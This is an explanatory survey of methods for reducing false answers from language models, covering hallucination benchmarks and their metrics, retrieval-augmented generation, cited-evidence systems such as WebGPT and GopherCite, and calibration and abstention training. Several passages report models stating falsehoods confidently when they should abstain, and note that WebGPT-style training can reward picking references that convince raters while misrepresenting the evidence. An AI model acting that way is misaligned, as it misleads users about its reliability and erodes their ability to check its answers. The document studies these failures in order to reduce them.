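# Reducing false answers from language models: retrieval, cited evidence, calibration and abstention

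## The risk of false answers and how they are counted

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Researchers use the word *hallucination* for a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact, such as a wrong date or a reference to a paper that does not exist. To reduce hallucinations, developers can give the model documents to answer from, make it cite evidence, or train it to say how sure it is and to decline to answer when it is not sure enough.

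A language model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. To write, it picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from *pretraining*, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The procedure includes no check on whether the text is true.

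Developers then turn this predictor into an assistant through *post-training*. They may train it on sample answers written by people, and they rely heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, a human or an automatic grader scores them, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The model's behavior therefore depends heavily on the scores, including the score for *abstention*, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

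### Why likely text need not be true

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022), an early and influential paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas, one of them misinformation. It classed the spread of false or misleading information as a risk already observed, while some others on the list were only anticipated. In an invented example, a user asks how traffic rules differ between the UK and India, and the chatbot replies that cars drive on the left in India and on the right in the UK. Only the first half is correct, but a reader who knows that half is true may well trust the second.

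Weidinger and colleagues explain that language models predict likely text, and likelihood is an unreliable sign of truth. Web training data mixes factual prose with novels, jokes and deliberate disinformation, and a model that represents it faithfully has to give all of these some probability. Even training only on true sentences would not be enough. If the corpus contains the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", a model may give a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", which follows the same pattern but may be false. Word patterns are also a poor guide because a truth and its denial can look almost alike ("birds can fly", "birds cannot fly"). Some sentences are true only at certain times or from certain speakers. For example, "Obama is president" was true for eight years. They conclude that making models larger will not fully solve the problem.

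Some of the supporting evidence is dated, such as work showing that ELMo and BERT, two small early models, did not reliably distinguish a statement from its negation. Newer models have little trouble with this. More importantly, the argument is about pretraining and leaves out post-training, where developers can use a grader to score answers for truth rather than likelihood. The argument therefore explains well why falsehoods arise by default, but not how far developers can get rid of them afterwards.

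Weidinger and colleagues suggest that the origin of a harm may point to its remedy, though they warn that origin is an imperfect guide. They list better curation of training data, changes to the training algorithm, limits on who may use a model and for what, product design and public policy. For falsehoods in particular, they call for tools that test models against benchmarks of acceptable performance, and they note that developers must keep updating a model as the facts change. Their example of Leila's cat implies that better curation can prevent only some falsehoods.

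They also remark that a model that is right 99% of the time may "arguably" be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely on the better model. Out of 100 answers, the better model gives one falsehood and the worse model gives 50. If nobody checks the better model, its one falsehood gets through, so the worse model would do less damage by that count only if its users caught more than 49 of its 50 errors. That is a lot of checking, though perhaps not an absurd amount for a tool that everyone knows is wrong half the time. The remark also rests on people giving the more reliable model weightier jobs, where each error would do more harm. It remains a conjecture about users. If it is even partly right, a low error rate is not enough, and it also matters whether a model marks its doubtful answers as doubtful.

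The techniques address different parts of the problem. *Retrieval* means fetching documents from a collection or the web and giving them to the model before it answers. It can supply knowledge the model lacks, so it suits errors such as "Obama is president", where the facts have changed since training. Citing evidence lets readers check whether a passage supports the claim, although the passage itself may be wrong. Training for *calibration* (agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right at that confidence) and for abstention is meant to reduce misplaced confidence. If no document records Leila's pets, retrieval cannot help, and the best available answer is "I don't know".

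### SimpleQA

Testing whether these methods work requires counting false answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI test that became standard for a while. It has 4,326 short questions on science, technology, history, entertainment and other topics. The team collected them adversarially against GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, meaning that they looked for questions it failed to answer correctly. They also required each question to have a single, indisputable answer, which makes grading easy.

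Each response gets one of three grades: correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third grade makes the test useful here because it separates abstentions from wrong answers. Two models could each get 38% of the questions right, with one answering everything and getting 62% wrong while the other abstains on 52% and gets 10% wrong. They would have the same *accuracy* (correct answers as a share of all questions asked), but the first model's *error rate* (wrong answers as a share of all questions asked) would be about six times as high. Wei and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as it can and does not attempt those on which it lacks confidence.

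GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models of 2024, both scored under 40% on these questions, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark paper, and models often gave wrong answers when they should have abstained. Because the questions were chosen for their difficulty, these scores are weak evidence of how often the same models erred in ordinary use.

Web search has since made SimpleQA much easier. Each question has one short, indisputable answer that a search engine can usually find, so models with search enabled score close to the maximum. Without search, the test still measures memory. Later benchmarks such as HalluHard use questions that stay hard even with search.

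### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Many of the hallucination figures in the news in 2026 come from a different test by Artificial Analysis, a company that independently evaluates AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 economically relevant topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Under the scoring Artificial Analysis (2025) announced at launch, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention earns nothing. The overall score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero.

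If a correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining scores zero, then answering with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining only when *p* is above one half.

The company revised the test in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, then added new ones and repaired faulty ones, so scores are not comparable across versions. An AI grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

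Besides accuracy and the net score, the company publishes a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

This rate divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right. It is meant to measure how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance. That is useful to know, but it differs from the share of all questions on which the model states a falsehood, and a model can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other.

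Suppose two models each take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 90 right and 9 wrong, and abstains once. Its hallucination rate is 90%, because it gave wrong answers to 9 of the 10 questions it didn't get right. Model B gets 40 right and 18 wrong, and abstains 42 times, so its rate is 18 out of 60, or 30%. B's hallucination rate is a third of A's, even though B gave twice as many wrong answers. The net score ranks A higher, with 81 for A and 22 for B.

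The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose model B learned the answers to all 42 questions on which it abstained, and its other answers stayed the same. It would then have 82 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate would rise from 30% to 100%, although it gave no new wrong answers.

A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate if it abstains on nearly every question it can't answer. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

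### Reading the current scores

Since the hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, the error rate can be calculated from it: error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy). As a check, accuracy minus the error rate should equal the net score. The table applies this to four leading models, using version 1.1 results from Artificial Analysis and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The results date from around the start of November 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Figures marked "≈" are calculated from the others, so they may be off by about a point because of rounding, and the rate for Fable 5.1 may be off by rather more.

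| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (share of questions not answered correctly) | Error rate (share of all questions) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | ≈4.6% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ≈65% | 50% | ≈17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | ≈2% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ≈69% | ≈22% | 46 |

The two Google models abstain far more readily than the two from Anthropic. Carbon, Argon's successor, has a false-answer rate nearly three times as high as Argon's. Out of every hundred questions, Carbon gets ten more right than Argon and two or three more wrong, which most users would probably accept.

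Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, although Fable 5.1 gives about ten times as many wrong answers. It also gives 20 more correct answers per hundred questions, which offsets its extra errors when each error subtracts one point. If each error subtracted two points, Argon would score about 44 and Fable 5.1 about 24. We can't tell from the data which penalty is right. Someone brainstorming may prefer Fable 5.1, while someone looking up a drug dose without a way to check it should prefer Argon.

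Journalists regularly use the wrong denominator for hallucination rates. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported on November 13 that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", citing AA-Omniscience as updated on November 7. This treats the rate as a share of all questions. The figure also seems to belong to another model. If Carbon had a rate of 4.2% and an accuracy of 58%, it would give wrong answers to 4.2% of the 42% of questions it did not answer correctly, or 1.8% of all questions. Its net score would then be 56, but the published score is 54 and the published rate is 11%. Unless the scores moved in early November, 4.2% is probably Argon's rate, which the company rounds to 4%. Voss also describes the model as having the lowest rate among those that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, which fits Argon. The two mistakes nearly cancel, because Carbon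 does give wrong answers to between 4% and 5% of all questions.

Other coverage varied in accuracy. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, correctly noted that Carbon's hallucination rate was higher than Argon's, but Martindale (2026), in the headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. An earlier article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defined the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, then gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. Those figures can't both be shares of all the questions, because they add up to 142%. The correct denominator for the rate is the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. The model therefore gave wrong answers to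 about 40% of all questions, and subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the article's overall score of 13 for the model.

Although the rate can mislead, it can show a change that accuracy misses. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model's rate on the older version of the test was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest rise in accuracy. By the formula above, the number of wrong answers must have fallen by at least 44%. The small gain in knowledge cannot explain that drop, so the newer model must have abstained or given partial answers on many questions that the older one got wrong. A model can evidently become more willing to admit ignorance without knowing much more.

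AA-Omniscience tests models without tools, so all of these scores describe models answering from memory. An assistant with web search can look for the answer instead of guessing or abstaining.

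## Retrieval and cited evidence

When an assistant searches the web and cites a source, its answer may draw on a document it fetched even though the cited passage doesn't support the claim. If the passage does support the claim, the claim may still be false.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answers questions and quotes a web page as evidence. Asked on what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite found the poem, quoted four lines of it and answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977". The quoted lines mention the dry pubs but give no date, so they don't support the answer. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reports the company's slogan. Human raters marked this claim as supported, although it is false.

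A passage can also support a claim that the model got from somewhere else. GopherCite writes its answer first and then picks a quotation, and Menick and colleagues say their method does not guarantee that the quotation is the reason for the answer. The model may have answered from memory and then found a passage that agrees. This hardly matters to a reader checking the claim, but it means that a good citation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

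### Retrieval-augmented generation

Giving a model documents to answer from is usually called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who built their system at Facebook's AI laboratory. They split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. An *encoder*, a small neural network, turned each passage into a vector (a list of numbers) in advance.

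When a question *x* comes in, a second encoder turns it into a vector as well. The system scores each passage by taking the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores (five or ten during training) and converts the scores into a probability p(*z* | *x*) for each passage *z*. A language model called BART then reads the question together with each passage separately, and gives every possible answer *y* a probability p(*y* | *x*, *z*). The system adds these up over the *k* passages, weighting each by its retrieval probability:

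p(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ p(*z* | *x*) × p(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Suppose the system retrieves three passages with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first is misleading, and with it BART gives the right answer a probability of only 0.2. With either of the others, BART gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. The total is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.55, so the right answer is still the most likely one even though the top passage was misleading. But the passage probabilities measure how well each passage matches the question, not how reliable it is. If all three passages contained the same error, combining them would not remove it.

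A variant computes the sum separately for each token instead of once for the whole answer, so one sentence can combine facts from several passages. In both versions, Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and BART together to make correct answers more probable, without labels showing which passage to retrieve. They kept the passage encoder fixed to avoid recomputing 21 million vectors. They also showed that swapping in a different version of Wikipedia updates the system's answers without retraining, which can correct outdated claims such as "Obama is president."

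Lewis and colleagues tested factuality by having RAG and BART, which had no retrieval, write clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and asking people to compare 452 pairs. The evaluators found RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs, BART's in 7.1%, and both factual in 17%. In the remaining third or so, presumably neither clue was good. Retrieval helped a great deal but still left many bad clues, though BART was a small model even for 2020.

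On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, RAG answered 44.5% correctly, against 36.6% for the best system that answered without retrieval. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, RAG was still right 11.8% of the time, because BART could use what it had learned in training. Lewis and colleagues count this as an advantage over systems that can only copy from a passage, and it does improve accuracy. But RAG also kept answering when its search had failed, and nearly nine in ten of those answers were wrong. It was trained only to produce the right answer, so it never learned to report that it had found nothing.

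### Systems that show their evidence

RAG gave readers no citations. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to collect them with a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a summary of where it was and issued one command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. After browsing, it answered the question using the passages it had quoted.

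The team first trained the model to imitate people, using about 6,000 examples of them answering questions with the same browser. Nearly all the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). People then compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers, and the team used most of these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which predicts which answer a person would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest, a method called *best-of-n*. Raters preferred the chosen answer to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model helped less, and added little when combined with best-of-n.

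Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. They judged accuracy, coherence and usefulness together, so these figures don't measure how many answers were false. Nakano and colleagues did not measure hallucinations on these questions directly, because their raters had trouble spotting subtle ones.

WebGPT was tested for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to catch people who hold common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. GPT-3 without the browser scored lower on both measures, even with a cautious prompt that led it to reply "I have no comment" to about half the questions, which counts as true. WebGPT almost always tried to answer, sometimes from very poor sources. For example, it answered one question by saying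 that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

Nakano and colleagues also warned that their training rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Citations make an answer look more authoritative, so users may check it less. Weidinger and colleagues had a similar worry about models that are right 99% of the time.

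GopherCite followed a few months later. It sent the user's question to Google, read long stretches of the resulting pages and produced a claim, a page title and a quotation. Software restricted the quotation to text that appeared word for word on the page, so the model could not invent one. As with WebGPT, the team trained a reward model on human comparisons, in this case about 33,000, and used it for reinforcement learning and to choose among many candidate answers. The reward model received only the quotation, without the surrounding page, because users would see only the quotation. It therefore could not detect a quotation taken out of context.

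Raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported on 115 Natural Questions, and 67% on 121 questions from ELI5. Human annotators' reference answers, with evidence the annotators supplied, scored 83.5% on the Natural Questions set. With so few questions, the margins of error are six or seven points. Much of the performance came from generating many answers and picking the best. On Natural Questions, the model without reinforcement learning passed only 50% of the time with its first answer, but 80% with the best of 64.

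Menick and colleagues also used the reward model to make GopherCite abstain. If the best answer scored below a threshold, the system replied "I don't know". When it answered only 70% of the questions, the share of those answers that were good rose from 80% to just over 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to just over 80% on ELI5.

Abstaining also withholds good answers, which these percentages don't show. If GopherCite answered all of 100 Natural Questions, it would give 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it answered only 70, it would give about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones. It would therefore lose about 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more harm than a good one does good. The trade is much better on the ELI5 questions, where abstaining would lose about 11 good answers and avoid 19 bad ones. Abstention is most useful when the system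 is often wrong and its scores reliably indicate which answers are doubtful.

All these figures measure support, and on TruthfulQA many supported answers were false. Raters marked 59% of GopherCite's answers as supported and plausible, but only 22% as truthful. Gopher, the underlying model, was truthful 31% of the time when it answered without any documents. GopherCite therefore gave more false answers to these questions than Gopher did, partly because it declined or hedged less. Raters were instructed not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it to be false, yet they accepted the claim that Red Bull gives you wings. They also accepted a claim that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, which came from a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

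WebGPT did much better on the same test, which is a little surprising. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the teams used different models and raters. But WebGPT's raters had instructions to look for trustworthy sources, while GopherCite used whatever Google returned, which probably explains part of the gap.

DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, used retrieved evidence in conversation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how the model writes a search query after reading the dialogue so far, so a follow-up question that makes no sense on its own can still produce a sensible search. The program sends the query to Google and adds a page title and a fragment of the page to the dialogue as an extra turn. The model then writes its reply with that turn in its context. The user can see the fragment as supporting evidence, but not which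 part of it, if any, the model used.

### HalluHard

Assistants that search and cite sources are now common, and short-answer tests such as SimpleQA have become too easy for them. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder benchmark, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, and each prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

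Outside programming, an automatic judge splits the replies into single claims and looks up the source of each. It checks whether the reference exists as described and whether its content supports the claim. If either check fails, Fan and colleagues count the claim as a hallucination. This definition differs from that of a plausible falsehood because it includes true claims with bad citations and excludes false claims that their sources support, so GopherCite's answer about Red Bull would pass. For programming, the judge instead looks for invented packages and functions, and a single one fails the whole reply.

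Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the models tested, had an average hallucination rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it. Search lowered the average for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on from 54% to 38%. Each average combines three rates measured per claim with one measured per reply. On medical guidelines, search cut the rate for Opus 4.5 from 86% to 29%, but it did not help everywhere. Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search on programming (29% against 26%), as did GPT-5.2 on legal cases (36% against 34%).

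For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the problem was the reference itself. Subtracting that rate from the total gives the share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

| Model, on research questions | Claims that fail | Reference missing or misdescribed | Real reference, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 75% | 28% | ≈47% |
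| The same, with search | 53% | 6% | ≈46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 39% | ≈45% |
| The same, with search | 30% | 7% | ≈23% |

Search removed most bad references for both models, but the share of claims that misreport a real source barely changed for GPT-5.2. That comparison slightly understates the benefit of search, because a model that cites more real sources has more chances to misreport one. Among claims with a sound reference, the unsupported share fell from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from about 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5.

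An unsupported claim with a real reference is harder to catch than an invented reference. A reader can find out in seconds that a paper doesn't exist, but may have to read much of a real one to find that it doesn't contain the claim. One claim in the benchmark was that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference given was the SimpleQA paper, which is real but states that the answers must not change over time.

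Part of the problem was that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedias, and Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference between the two. If so, Opus 4.5 did better partly by choosing sources it could read. That is sensible for an assistant, but it makes the result weaker evidence of how well the model reports a difficult paper.

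The judge also makes mistakes. It can fetch whole documents, but it bases its verdict on excerpts of about 1,500 words, so it may miss a supporting passage elsewhere. On about 120 claims that two people also checked, it agreed with their consensus on content 88% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. An error of a few percentage points in either direction would not change the overall findings much.

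Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later in the conversation, and outside programming the hallucination rate tended to rise with each turn. Retrieval alone does not prevent errors from carrying over, because the model's input also includes its earlier reply.

These models date from late 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Newer models hallucinated less on the benchmark (without search or reasoning, GPT-5's rate was 72% and GPT-5.2's was 59%), so the rate for current assistants is probably below 30%.

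### When search finds nothing reliable

Better search has nearly eliminated false answers to questions with short, well-documented answers. Fan and colleagues expect that more computation and proper reading of sources will reduce unsupported details, and an assistant that can open a PDF should misreport fewer papers.

But better search can't supply a document that nobody has written. Menick and colleagues note that GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because articles debunking the 10% myth exist. Few people have written that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so there was plenty to quote for the false answer but nothing for the true one. Menick and colleagues also mention claims such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which no short passage is likely to state. A present-day agent could check that claim by looking up every president's occupation,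 so the example shows a limit of single quotations more than a limit of search.

News is a harder case, because a false story can spread before anyone has checked it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Several repeated misinformation, both before and after the charity published its own articles on the claims. Before publication, a search might have found little except the false story. Afterwards a correction was available, so better retrieval, or better judgment about which source to trust, could fix those failures. Full Fact chose claims it knew to be false, so its findings show that such failures happen in deployed products but can't be used to estimate how often users encounter them.

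A good source can mislead when others contradict it. For example, an assistant may accurately cite a study that several later studies failed to replicate, and a reader who checks the citation will find nothing wrong. Nakano et al. and Menick et al. both suggest having a second model search for evidence against the claim. This would help when the contrary evidence is on the web, but not when the only available source is wrong.

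Models also give false answers about obscure subjects, for a related reason. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and rarely cited papers, and about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and were more likely to give false answers about the real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure titles appear in the training data just enough to encourage a guess, whereas invented titles don't appear at all. A search that finds only a passing mention of a paper may also encourage a guess, and it gives the model a source to cite.

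## Calibration and learning to say "I don't know"

Whether a model should guess about an obscure paper depends on how likely the guess is to be right. The model therefore needs to estimate that probability well and be trained to act on it.

### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *q*, a fraction *q* of the answers it gives at that level are right. Of the answers it marks as 80% certain, for example, 80% should be right. Tests rarely have enough answers at each exact level, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and calculate the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

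ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

An ECE of zero is perfect. The *Brier score*, which uses no bins, is the average of (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

A model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer and is right half the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a second model is also right half the time, but assigns 90% confidence to half its answers and 10% to the rest, and is right at those rates. Its ECE is also zero, but users could keep the 90% answers and ignore the others. The Brier score distinguishes the two models, at 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

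A model that always abstains has an undefined expected calibration error (ECE) because it gives no answers. It never misleads anyone about its confidence, but it is also useless. A calibration figure therefore means little without the model's accuracy and abstention rate.

### When abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering is worth on average

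*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is positive when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so the model should answer only if *p* is above the confidence threshold *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 3, the threshold is 0.75. A model that is 60% likely to be right should abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. With *L* = 1, as on AA-Omniscience, the threshold is 0.5. With *L* = 0, it is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970.

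The rule is only as good as the estimate of *p*. The model that assigns 50% to everything would abstain on every question at *L* = 3 and answer every question at *L* = 0.5. The model that assigns either 90% or 10% would answer half the questions at both values of *L* and get 90% of those right.

### What models know about their own knowledge

Language models have some information about which of their answers are right. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models whether their own proposed answers were true or false, and used the probability of the reply "true" as a measure of confidence. They summed up the results in their title, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, but that post-training made it less so. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and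 colleagues, 2025) cites that report among the evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning often damages calibration.

In 2025, Anthropic examined the internal workings of one of its models and found part of the mechanism by which it abstains. *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (Naru News, 2026) explains that a circuit that produces "I don't know" was on by default, and a signal for familiar names switched it off. The model therefore answered questions about a famous basketball player and abstained on an unfamiliar name. But the model can recognize a name without knowing the requested fact. When asked for a paper by a well-known researcher, it named a famous paper that the researcher hadn't written. This may also be why the models in Fan and colleagues' experiment gave more false answers about obscure real works than about invented ones, although nobody has traced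 the circuit in those models.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Their internal states differed between solvable and unsolvable problems, yet the models often failed to abstain on the unsolvable ones. So at least some false answers occur because the model doesn't use information it already has, and training might fix those.

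### Fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels

The simplest training method is *R-Tuning*. Developers ask the model each training question several times and check the answers. If the model fails, they replace the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know", then train the model on the edited data.

The labels are crude. In the version that Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used for comparison in *TIAR*, a question counted as unknown only if the model got all 256 attempts wrong. A question that the model gets right 1% of the time would be labelled known in about 92% of cases, although the model should abstain on it under any sensible error penalty. The labels also describe the model as it was before training.

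Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared R-Tuning with several other methods by training Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on Natural Questions. After R-Tuning, wrong answers fell from 55% to 18%, but right answers also fell, from 39% to 25%. The training transferred poorly to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The original model answered 82% correctly, while the R-Tuned one abstained on 88% and got only 10% right. R-Tuning seems to have trained the model to say "I don't know" habitually, with little relation to whether it could answer correctly.

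### Separate rewards for right, wrong and abstaining

Reinforcement learning lets developers set the value of abstaining directly. An ordinary reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so *L* = 0 and the model should always guess. A *three-way reward* gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at one half.

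The table gives Gao and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, with the scores calculated from them.

| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −17 | −127 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 6 | −30 |
| Ordinary reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 13 | −75 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23 | 0 |
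| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26 | −7 |

The ordinary reward produced the most right answers and eliminated abstention. Compared with it, the three-way reward cut wrong answers by about three quarters but produced 21 fewer right answers per hundred questions. With the three-way reward, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, abstained on 83% of the questions.

Gao and colleagues attribute this excess to an "abstention trap". Their training algorithm samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always score above average. Such groups are common early in training, so the model learns to abstain before it has had much chance to find right answers.

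KARL, the paper's own method, adjusts the reward for each group of responses. If any response is right, abstaining gets the same penalty as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining earns a point. An early phase of training also uses the ordinary reward on some questions, so that the model first learns to give more right answers. The trained model transferred much better than R-Tuning's. On ARC-Challenge, it answered 80% of questions correctly and abstained on 9%.

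KARL beats the three-way reward only if the error penalty *L* is below 1.5, because it gives about eight more right answers and five more wrong ones per hundred questions. The extra answers make sense, since a single lucky answer in the group is enough for KARL to discourage abstaining. At *L* = 3, none of the methods does noticeably better than always abstaining, although none was designed for so high a penalty.

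Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining, *a*, while keeping 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The threshold for answering is then (1 + *a*)/2. Granite-3.3-2B, a very small model, got 47% of a set of medical multiple-choice questions right when it had to answer. It abstained on 7% of questions at *a* = −0.25 (threshold 0.375), 78% at *a* = 0 (threshold 0.5), and all of them at *a* = 0.3 (threshold 0.65). A model that could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and so relied on its average accuracy, would behave much like this. Qwen-3-4B did better. At *a* = 0.3 it abstained on 41% of questions and got about 82% of the rest right, up from 67.5% when it answered everything. With only about 100 test questions, small differences are not meaningful, but Granite's swing from 7% to 100% abstention is far too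 large to be chance.

The same approach failed on open-ended mathematics. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces, and Granite abstained on only 0.03% of problems before training. Training it first on examples of abstention helped, but also reduced the number of right answers.

### Unanswerable questions

Some questions have answers that a particular model can't give, and others have no answer at all, for instance because they leave out a necessary fact. A model can learn to abstain on one kind but not the other.

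*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details and unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training covers.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) shows how models trained with an ordinary reward answer questions that have no answer. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite competition problems so that they could no longer be answered. One problem gave the average of a set of consecutive positive integers after one had been erased, and the rewritten version left out that the integers began with 1. A model trained with an ordinary reward assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37. After such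 training, four small models abstained on at most 16% of unanswerable questions, and usually on about 1%.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, restored much of the abstention. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the abstention rate on unanswerable mathematics questions written by people rose from 8% to 85%. On unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, it rose from 9% to 99%. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell by zero to seven percentage points, depending on the test. The answerable test questions were all mathematical, so these results don't show whether the model also began to abstain on factual questions it could answer. The smallest of the four models, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, barely learned to abstain on unanswerable mathematics.

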